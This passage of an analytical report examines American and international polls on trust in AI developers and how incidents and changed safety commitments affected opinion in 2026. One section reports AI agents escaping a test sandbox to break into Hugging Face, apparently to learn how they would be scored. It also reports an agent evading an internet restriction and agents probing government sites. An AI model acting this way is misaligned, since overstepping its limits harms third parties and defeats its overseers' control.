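A random half of each group could also read a critic's reply, such as a claim that the promise is a ploy before a stock listing. Everyone should answer the questions again two weeks later. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that 394 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five, so six groups would need 2,364 people. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many. The same 2,364 people would also be enough to detect whether the critic's reply weakens one message by 0.4 standard deviations more than another, but detecting a gap of 0.2 would again take about four times as many.

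Comparing the vague promise with the specific one would be the most informative. If both raised trust equally, companies could gain trust with promises that don't commit them to anything, as critics of their safety language suspect. If only the specific promise raised trust, or only the one that an auditor had confirmed, the public would be harder to fool than those critics fear. Brodeur and colleagues paid 75 cents per person for their survey. At that rate, 2,364 participants would cost less than $2,000 before the recruitment website's fees.

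## Surveys of trust in AI developers

Only a minority of Americans trust AI developers, according to every recent poll about the companies or their leaders as a group. The share ranges from about one in seven to one in three, largely because pollsters asked about different things.

### What recent polls found

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) has the newest figure. In November, 33% of American adults had confidence in technology leaders, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked specifically about the leaders of AI companies, and 24% of adults had "a lot of" or "some" trust in them, including just 3% who had a lot. Gallup and Bentley University's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers all businesses that use AI, so respondents may have been thinking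 of a bank or a supermarket.

Some sponsors have an interest in the results. Anthropic (2026) paid for the largest survey, which YouGov carried out, and published it alongside its own policy proposals. Laughlin (2026) wrote *The AI Trust Report* for Morning Consult, which sells brand tracking to companies and so benefits if they worry about distrust. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) comes from a consultancy that advises clients on technology and public opinion. A sponsor chooses the questions and the headline. Its interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, however, and Anthropic published a very unflattering one about its own industry.

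| Survey | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | November 2026, US adults | Confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% have confidence |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
| Gallup | 2026, US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
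| Laughlin | 6 May 2026, 1,048 US adults | Whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly | "No" leads "yes" by 14 points |
| Laughlin | March and April 2026, US adults | Trust in each AI brand to do the right thing | Average brand: 25% trust, 17% distrust, 58% no opinion |
| Veleonis | 2–4 May 2026, 1,566 registered voters | Which of eight companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% none or unsure, Google first with 10% |
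| Anthropic | November and December 2025, 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |

### How the question changes the answer

Morning Consult got opposite results within a few weeks. More people trusted than distrusted the average AI brand "to do the right thing", but more people distrusted than trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly. Someone who sees the name Gemini may think of a useful answer it gave her, while the words "AI companies" are more likely to remind her of the news. "The right thing" is also vague enough to mean little more than decent customer service. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll about the heads of major AI companies, is similarly vague because it doesn't specify what people would be trusting them to do.

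Anthropic's question is closer to being about the companies' right to decide. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed and below the federal government's 20%. The order was reversed when Morning Consult asked about using AI responsibly, with AI companies at a net score of −14 (the percentage who trust them minus the percentage who don't) and the federal government at −28. The two surveys were months apart and listed different institutions, but the reversal makes sense if people think companies handle AI more competently than officials do and still don't want companies in charge.

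Veleonis let people choose "none". Without the 59% who chose no company or weren't sure, Google's 10% would have been 24% of the remaining answers, and a press release could have called it America's most trusted AI developer. But the 59% may itself combine people who distrust AI developers with people who don't know enough to judge them.

Surveys that present a list of statements find low agreement with almost all of them. Laughlin reports that just 12% of adults agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% agreed with neither statement, so the 12% figure does not mean that the other 88% distrust the leaders. Similarly, 20% agreed that there is a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation, whereas 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned about AI threatening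 human survival. Events between May and September may explain some of that gap, but it is also much easier to be concerned about a possibility than to endorse a claim about particular products.

All these questions measure people's own approval (propriety), and none measures how far they think others approve (validity).

### Do people trust developers that stress safety?

If talking about safety earned trust, people should trust Anthropic more than its rivals, but any comparison has to allow for how few people know the company. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of Google, Microsoft and Meta, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Few respondents seem to have claimed to know companies they didn't, since only 1.8% said they had heard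 of Moros, a company invented for the survey.

People can hear of a company without forming an opinion of it, and 73% of adults gave Morning Consult no opinion of Anthropic. The last column below excludes people who gave no opinion. For Anthropic, the calculation is 17 ÷ (17 + 9), or about 65%.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
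| Copilot (Microsoft) | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about 45% |

Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI, Meta and xAI, as we would expect if a reputation for safety helped. But its lead over OpenAI is small, and rounding alone could move Anthropic's figure by two points. Google and Microsoft score higher still, probably because people have used their other products for decades. Anthropic's score may also partly reflect who has heard of it. Alvarez and colleagues found that men were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those who had at most finished high school. Men and graduates generally trust AI brands more.

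The leaders' ratings are less consistent across surveys. Veleonis reports that voters gave all eight executives in its survey negative net ratings, including −3 for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, −33 for Dario Amodei, −51 for Sam Altman and −66 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. However, The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in a CNBC survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, about three-quarters didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% for Altman and Zuckerberg.

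It is unlikely that three-quarters of young Americans had formed a view of Amodei, since so few adults had one of his company. Many respondents may have distrusted him only in the way they would distrust a stranger with their house keys, without suspecting him of wrongdoing. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) notes that more than two-thirds distrusted each of the seven technology executives in the survey. This suggests that many people were judging a type of person rather than seven individuals.

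Amodei, quoted by Common Dreams, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and thought that people had distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades. He doubted that public relations could help, and named "actually curing cancer" as one of the few things that might. Distrust of the whole industry would explain the similar scores in the CNBC survey, but it doesn't fit well with Veleonis' results, in which voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI negatively by 20 to 42 points. A cure for cancer would also mainly show that the companies are capable. In Anthropic's own survey, curing disease was the most common hope for AI, but when people chose what would ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most common answers were making companies legally liable for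 harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%).

Executives' warnings have not persuaded many people that the industry is candid, either. In May, 13% of adults agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, while 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. These answers are about the industry as a whole, so respondents could have a better opinion of Anthropic. A pollster could test this by asking people which developer warns most about AI, then comparing how much those who answer correctly trust each company.

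### Companies or governments?

Americans who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the government to regulate them. Veleonis found that 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83% didn't trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. Two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

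People can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still not want AI companies to regulate themselves. Many Americans would prefer someone independent of both. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, more than twice the share for any government body. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

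Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country and well below the average of 54%. Wording probably matters here too, because when Pew asked Americans in spring 2025 whether they trusted their country to regulate AI *effectively*, 44% did and 47% didn't. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

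Trust in AI products also varies widely between countries. The table compares Ipsos' figures on governments with Morning Consult's net trust in ChatGPT, the brand it tracks in the most countries.

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly (2025) | Net trust in ChatGPT (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76% | +54.8 |
| India | 65% | +72.5 |
| South Africa | 55% | +50.2 |
| Germany | 49% | +21.8 |
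| Brazil | 48% | +55.5 |
| Canada | 40% | +3.0 |
| Britain | 39% | +11.2 |
| Japan | 32% | +21.0 |
| United States | 31% | +18.0 |

People tend to trust companies more in countries where they also trust the state more. Across the 22 countries that appear in both sets of figures, the correlation is about 0.68, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). Part of this may be because people in some countries give more positive answers to survey questions whatever the subject. It is therefore safer to compare institutions within a country than to conclude that Indians trust OpenAI four times as much as Americans do.

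Laughlin's own figures don't quite support his claim that distrust is almost entirely confined to the English-speaking developed world. ChatGPT scored lower in Sweden (+10.5) and the Netherlands (+10.0) than in Britain or the United States. Even in Canada, which ranked last of 28 countries, slightly more people trusted it than distrusted it.

A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found a similar pattern among employees. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they used AI regularly, and similarly high shares trusted it. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and 40–48% trusted it. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age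 and education. But they asked about trust in AI at work, so the results are little evidence of how much people trust the companies that make it.

### Age, party and use

The youngest and oldest American adults are the least trusting. ChatGPT's net trust was +12.9 among people aged 18 to 29, +26.3 among those aged 30 to 44, +20.1 among those aged 45 to 64 and +10.3 among those over 65. In most other countries, only the oldest are notably less trusting. Gallup found that the share of American adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

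McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Young adults may have more to lose, since baby boomers may be retired before any job losses come.

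Republicans trust the industry more than Democrats do. Net trust in AI brands was 18.8 among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents. Gallup also found that Republicans trusted businesses the most, although the share with some trust had fallen from 41% to 35%. Axios (2026) quotes John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, as saying that the reputations of AI firms other than Anthropic had shifted to the right. Trust varies more by income than by party. AI companies scored +11 on using AI responsibly among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000.

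People who use AI a lot tend to trust its developers more. In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution listed, including AI companies, more than other people did. But they were about as likely as Americans overall to want the government involved in AI (74% compared with 71%).

This doesn't show that using AI makes people trust AI companies. Suppose that 40% of users and 10% of non-users trusted them, and that use caused the difference. When chatbot use rose from 31% to 49% of adults between May 2024 and April 2026, national trust would have risen by about five points. But net trust in AI brands fell from 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026, while use kept rising. Either newer users were more sceptical than early users, or something else was reducing trust among everyone.

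### Trust, perceived risk and support for regulation

Bullock and colleagues studied whether people who trust AI companies also fear AI less. They used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked the same 1,099 Americans about both between May and July 2023. They measured trust in the industry by averaging each person's answers to three questions.

| Question | Scale | Average |
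|---|---|---|
| How far do you trust the companies behind AI systems? | Slider from 1 to 7 | 3.42 |
| Do the creators of large language models put safety over profits? | No = 1, not sure = 4, yes = 7 | 3.19 |
| Can an AI's creators control all its current and future versions? | No = 1, not sure = 4, yes = 7 | about 3.4 |

The paper's figure of 4.84 for the last question is probably a misprint. It is identical to the figure for a question about governments, and only a value of about 3.41 fits the overall average of 3.34.

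People who trusted the industry more saw less risk from AI (a correlation of −0.39) and were less supportive of slowing its development (−0.41) or banning its most advanced forms (−0.26). Bullock and colleagues then compared people who were similar in age, sex, income, education, race, politics, and trust in government and in AI itself. Among them, one standard deviation more trust in the industry was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI. When they also compared people who saw similar risk from AI, the difference fell to 0.14, and the link between trust in the industry and support for bans disappeared.

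Comparing only people who see the same risk from AI can hide the effect of trust on support for a ban. Suppose a man trusts OpenAI, therefore thinks AI is safe, and therefore opposes a ban. His trust affects his view of bans through his view of the risk, so the comparison removes that effect. If fear of AI had instead made people distrust the companies, adjusting for perceived risk would be right. We can't tell which happened from a survey that measures everything at once, so we can't conclude that fear matters and trust hardly does.

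In Bullock and colleagues' raw data, trust in government has almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05). They write that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this link appears only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI. People who trust the government usually trust companies too, so a rise in trust in government might not increase demand for regulation.

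### Metaphors and trust in AI

How people describe AI is also related to how much they trust it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...", in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The largest groups were comparisons to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), while only 57 people called AI a thief.

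A program then scored how human-like each metaphor was:

score = log(probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

For "AI is a teacher", the program estimates how likely a writer would be to replace "AI" with "he" or "she" and how likely they would be to use "it". A metaphor counts as human-like if the score comparing the two is above zero. Cheng and colleagues also scored metaphors for warmth and competence by how close their meaning was to words for qualities such as kindness or skill. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

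Age, sex, race, use of AI and the date explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the three scores another 6%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

These results don't show that metaphors affect trust. A woman whose chatbot helped her find a job might both trust AI and call it an assistant because of that experience. Someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief to express that distrust. Adjusting for how much people use AI doesn't solve this problem, because two people can use it equally often and have very different experiences. Respondents also gave their metaphors before answering the trust questions, so writing "AI is like a thief" may have lowered some people's ratings.

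Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. Yet they advise designers to choose metaphors that produce a suitable level of trust, which would work only if metaphors affected trust. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned human-like wording in an experiment and found little effect on other opinions about AI. Cheng and colleagues also measured trust in AI rather than in its developers, so a respondent who compared AI to a calculator may not have been thinking about a company such as OpenAI.

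### Why people use products from companies they distrust

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Laughlin reports that the share of adults who don't trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

Most uses don't require much trust. Pew found that 42% of adults used chatbots to look for information and 38% of workers used them for their jobs, but only 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. A user who follows a chatbot's suggestion to a closed restaurant loses half an hour. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how much of the time people could trust information from AI. The Decoder reports that 21% said most or almost all of the time, although 51% had used AI for research. Many users presumably check the answers that matter to them.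 Americans also trust themselves to use AI responsibly (+16) far more than they trust any company to do so.

This explanation fits the 20% who get medical advice from chatbots less well, since a wrong answer could hurt them. Some of them may think a doubtful answer is better than none. Someone with a rash at midnight, for example, may have nobody else to ask, and can use the answer to decide whether to see a pharmacist in the morning.

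People may also trust a product more than its maker. In the United States, ChatGPT's net trust was +18 and OpenAI's was +9. The gap is partly because fewer people have an opinion of OpenAI. If everyone had one, and opinions split in the same proportions, OpenAI's score would still be only about +16.

Giving up a distrusted company's product also does little to prevent many of the harms people expect from AI, such as damage to elections, and the user loses the product's convenience. In Morning Consult's survey, more people expected AI to improve their daily lives than to worsen them (+7), but more expected it to harm than to help democracy and elections (−16) and privacy (−24).

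Distrust may matter more as products begin to act on people's behalf. A person can check an AI's answer about a restaurant's opening hours before setting out, but may not discover that an agent has made a bad investment until the money is gone. YouGov concluded from a poll of 1,287 Americans in December 2025 that greater exposure to AI had not led to greater trust, especially where personal data, money or health were involved. Fortune (2025) published a more hopeful finding from Edelman, a public relations firm, that people would be comfortable letting AI agents handle finances, health care and major purchases by an average of 5.5 to 1, if they trusted the technology. That condition makes the finding much less impressive, because people who trust the technology are already likely to be comfortable using it for such tasks.

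## Trust after incidents and changed commitments

In 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and six companies made new promises at the White House. If people's trust depends on how developers behave, polls from before and after these events should show it changing. They show little change, but most of them covered AI in general, not the company responsible.

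### How organisations repair legitimacy

In his 1995 article, Suchman also described what an organisation can do after a failure or scandal. The organisation usually begins by giving an account of what happened. If a chatbot has shown some users other people's private conversations, for example, its maker can choose from four kinds of account.

- A denial: no private conversations leaked. This works well if it is true, but a company that later has to retract it ends up with two scandals.
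- An excuse: the conversations leaked, but a contractor caused it. The company admits the harm and disputes its own responsibility.
- A justification: the company did it for a good reason. Perhaps the feature at fault also lets parents see what their children are asking.
- An explanation: an engineer changed a setting, and the test that should have caught the mistake didn't run. The company hopes that people will see an understandable error in an otherwise normal business.

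An account may not be enough, so Suchman also recommended restructuring, in which the organisation admits a limited fault and visibly changes the part that failed. It might dismiss the executive in charge, or bring in outside monitors to make future misconduct harder to hide. Finally, he advised managers not to panic. In a crisis they often stop listening or change everything at once, and either can drive away supporters.

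Suchman wrote about how an organisation can regain acceptance, whether or not it deserves it. An AI developer that has lost control of a system may need to take drastic action, such as halting the system's training, even if that alarms people.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish both plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models.

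The company justified the revision, in Suchman's sense, by arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's "middle way", and it has some force, because keeping a promise can do harm when circumstances have changed. Anthropic also announced the revision when it could have kept the old wording and ignored it.

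But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and it is hard mainly because competitors carry on, so a pledge that lapses when they do does little to constrain the company. By Mayer and colleagues' standard, the best test of a company's integrity is whether it keeps a promise once doing so becomes hard, and Anthropic did badly on that test. Its decision in November to delay training its next model shows that it will still slow down sometimes, but now at its own discretion.

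The public's reaction is hard to detect. Fewer than half of American voters had heard of Anthropic in March, so most people can't have lost trust in it over a clause in its policy. The best data from the period are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed Americans in late winter and early summer and interviewed 1,241 of them both times. The share of adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Comparing the two full samples, Annenberg puts the change between −7.2 and +2.4 points. Comparing the two answers from each person interviewed twice narrows the range to between −5.1 and +2.3, because differences between people no longer add noise.

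The survey could detect a change when there was one. People apparently reacted to AI when it might affect their own area. Over the same four months, opposition to new local data centres rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, much more than chance would produce.

Even so, the Annenberg survey cannot be used to measure how the revision affected Anthropic's standing. Its questions were about AI, not trust in developers. Its first round also ran from 17 February to 20 March, so some people answered before the new policy took effect and others afterwards. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Defense Department during the same weeks, which would further complicate any comparison of the two groups.

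### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to match dangerous capabilities with safeguards. In July 2026 it was testing how well its agents could hack, in what should have been a closed environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

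OpenAI responded with an explanation and some restructuring. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR published an independent one. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate and publish such embarrassing findings.

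A similar but smaller incident followed on 20 September, when, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as a web browser. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. A week later, Reuters passed on a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

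A second failure makes the first explanation less convincing, since people may reasonably ask what the company fixed in August. When people compare developers by counting known incidents, a developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them will also seem worse than one that doesn't look. Anthropic, for example, checked its own evaluations after the attack and disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations.

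### Did opinion change after the break-in?

Since March 2026, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked Americans, "How would you describe the impact artificial intelligence (AI) is having on society today?" (Ipsos, 2026). In May, 35% said it was negative, 10% said positive, and 54% chose "mix of positive and negative".

The share of Americans who called AI's effect negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September figure came from a four-day poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 11% called the effect positive. Reuters wrote that the remaining half were unsure or didn't answer. Only 2% skipped the question in May, so most of that half probably had a mixed opinion.

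The rise from 36% to 39% looks like a reaction to the summer's news, but it could easily be chance. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin for the difference between two polls is larger, because both can be wrong in opposite directions. If both had been simple random samples of 1,277 people, the 95% margin for the difference would be:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.0375

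That is nearly four points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. If opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about one time in eight.

The real margin is probably slightly wider, because weighting a sample to match the population adds some uncertainty. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults for its regular August poll, and if weighting had the same effect as in May, the margin would be about 3.9 points. The percentages are also rounded, so 36% and 39% could be two to four points apart.

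The timing also makes it harder to attribute the rise to the break-in. The attack and OpenAI's first admission both came between the May and August polls, when the negative share rose by only one point. The detailed account of the attack came between the August and September polls. The four-point rise from May to September is just outside the margin of error, but the unrounded rise could fall within it, and the comparison is between a low reading and the highest one in the series.

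Reuters and Ipsos would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point rise. They interviewed more than that for a different AI poll in early October, so they are sometimes willing to pay for a sample that large.

### Too many events at once

If opinion did worsen between late August and 20 September, any of several events could have contributed. In those four weeks, OpenAI and METR published their reports, OpenAI released a model that it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Amodei called for a slower pace, his rivals agreed, and the president rejected the idea. A person who heard about all of these events might not know which one had made them more pessimistic.

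In the same poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% thought a slowdown would be good. Yet 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The companies' statements evidently hadn't reassured most people, but we can't tell from one poll whether worry was rising or falling. It would help to know whether the 69% were more or less worried than the rest, although people who follow AI news may have been more worried to begin with.

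Comparing companies would better separate the effects of the events. If the break-in damaged OpenAI in particular, trust in OpenAI should have fallen more than trust in Google. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's net trust fell from +9 to +2 in the month after it admitted responsibility, while Google's fell from +23 to +20, three of OpenAI's seven lost points would look like a general decline and the other four would look specific to OpenAI. Morning Consult tracks trust in AI brands and may already have the data. The method would miss part of the damage, though, if people blamed Google for what OpenAI's agents did.

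### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Parts of it resembled a July 2023 pledge to the Biden administration, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules only three weeks before it signed the accord.

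Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the Accord states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply. The auditors would count as monitors in Suchman's terms, and they raise the same doubts about independence as Amodei's embedded evaluators.

Reuters and Ipsos began their larger poll of 4,506 adults the day after the signing. They found that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans. These results suggest that the Accord had not satisfied voters. However, many of them may not have heard of it yet, and CNA does not report that the poll asked about the Accord itself.

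The poll also found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as 14 months earlier, in August 2025. Either the year's incidents had little effect on this fear, or something else offset the increase they caused. Perhaps most people who could imagine AI escaping human control already believed that it might, so the break-in only confirmed what they thought.

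### Polls from October to December

Later polls were also unfavourable to AI, but they are easy to misread as evidence of a collapse. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% chose "too fast". In a poll later that month by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

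The 18-point gap between that 57% and September's 39% does not show that hostility to AI rose by that much in a month, because the two polls gave people different choices. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

| Poll | Chose a middle answer | Negative | Positive |
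|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | 54% | 35% | 10% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | up to 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Pew, cited by Roser | 37% | 52% | 9% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | apparently not offered | 57% | 42% |

When people had to choose in October, 42% said AI was good for society, about four times the positive share in September. This doesn't mean that AI had become four times as popular, and the rise in negative answers deserves the same scepticism. Still, Roser finds that negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, so Americans' general view is clearly negative.

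In the October poll, 73% also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The break-in may have raised the first figure, but we can't tell by how much without results for the same question from before July.

Pew Research Center's November survey is the most relevant of the late polls because it measured confidence in technology leaders rather than opinions about AI. But it covers leaders of the whole industry, so a loss of trust in OpenAI alone would barely affect the results.

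### Does admitting danger cost trust?

*What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), a *Fortune* article, describes a television commercial in which Anthropic advertised its worries. The commercial, "There's hope in hard questions", opens on a burning house, then shows a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asks questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman said he had thought it was satire.

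Gioino argues that such messages backfire. Engineers, safety researchers and corporate customers may see Anthropic's concern as diligence, but she thinks everyone else remembers only that AI companies are bringing about a dystopia. She compares AI companies with airlines, which by the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. In the 1980s Pan Am broke this taboo by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told her that the bombing finally persuaded the industry to give up the word "safe".

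The story is better evidence of the danger of false reassurance than of the danger of warnings. Pan Am had told passengers that they were safe, and the bombing proved it wrong. An AI accident would partly confirm Anthropic's warnings, though it would also make people ask why Anthropic had kept building AI. Airlines can say nothing about safety and passengers can still assume that someone checks the engines, because government inspectors certify the aircraft and independent investigators examine crashes. If AI developers stopped talking about danger now, the public would lose a source of information and get no independent inspection in its place.

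The commercial may also have been meant to build support for regulation. Unlike an airline trying to sell tickets, a company that believes its industry needs rules might accept losing some trust in return for that support. A critic would add that the commercial also serves the ordinary marketing purpose of distinguishing Anthropic from its competitors. Altman runs one of those competitors, so his reaction is weak evidence of how ordinary viewers felt.

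Amodei disputes the whole diagnosis. As Gioino reports, he wrote that the public's negative view came from the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, not from executives' talk of risk. Neither has much evidence. Gioino cites polls that show falling trust, but these don't separate people who saw the commercial from people who didn't. In the experiments on warnings, reading about catastrophe made people doubt that testing could make AI safe, but the experiments didn't measure trust in the company giving the warning.

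Both could be partly right. A viewer who had never connected chatbots with tombstones might trust AI less after seeing the commercial but think that Anthropic was at least being honest about it. Anthropic would then gain trust relative to OpenAI while trust in the whole industry fell, which would explain why a rival might complain. To test this, researchers would have to ask viewers about AI, Anthropic and OpenAI separately.

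When a company admits a specific fault, such as "our agents broke into Hugging Face", it gives people a fact they can hold against it, unlike a general warning that "AI could be dangerous", which commits the company to nothing. Such an admission probably reduces trust more than the warning does at first, but it also gives people better grounds for trusting the company's next report.

### Genetically modified food and vaccines

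An article in IPS Journal looks for lessons in two other technologies that lost public confidence. The share of Americans who considered genetically modified food safe was 37% in 2014 and 27% in 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. The share who thought vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. These figures are second-hand, and differences between the surveys could explain part of the drop for modified food.

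The vaccine comparison fits AI well in one respect. Most people can't evaluate a clinical trial or the safety of an AI system, so they have to judge the institutions behind them. Many vaccine sceptics believe that manufacturers put profit before safety, that the industry controls its regulators, and that companies hide side effects. Critics of AI developers make all three accusations in almost the same words.

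But the evidence about danger is very different for AI. Scientists overwhelmingly consider genetically modified food safe, and vaccines go through trials and public approval before anyone sells them. Someone who refuses a measles vaccine because she distrusts the manufacturer is probably making a mistake. There is no comparable consensus that AI is safe, and its developers are among those who say it might be catastrophic, so a person who distrusts them may simply believe their warnings. An advertising campaign that raised confidence in AI developers might only make people less careful, whereas a health ministry that raises confidence in vaccines will usually save lives.

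Most of the rise in concern about AI came before the events of 2026, which is also evidence against explaining the loss of confidence by recent scandals. IPS Journal cites Pew figures showing that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. The Pew survey in Roser's comparison again puts the share at 52%.

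A single accident can still change a technology's future. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power plants. The country already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, so the accident added to decades of distrust. Something similar could happen with AI. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt no one physically, so the small response to it in polls is a poor guide to how the public would react if an AI system killed as many people as executives have warned it could.

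### Is the distrust warranted?

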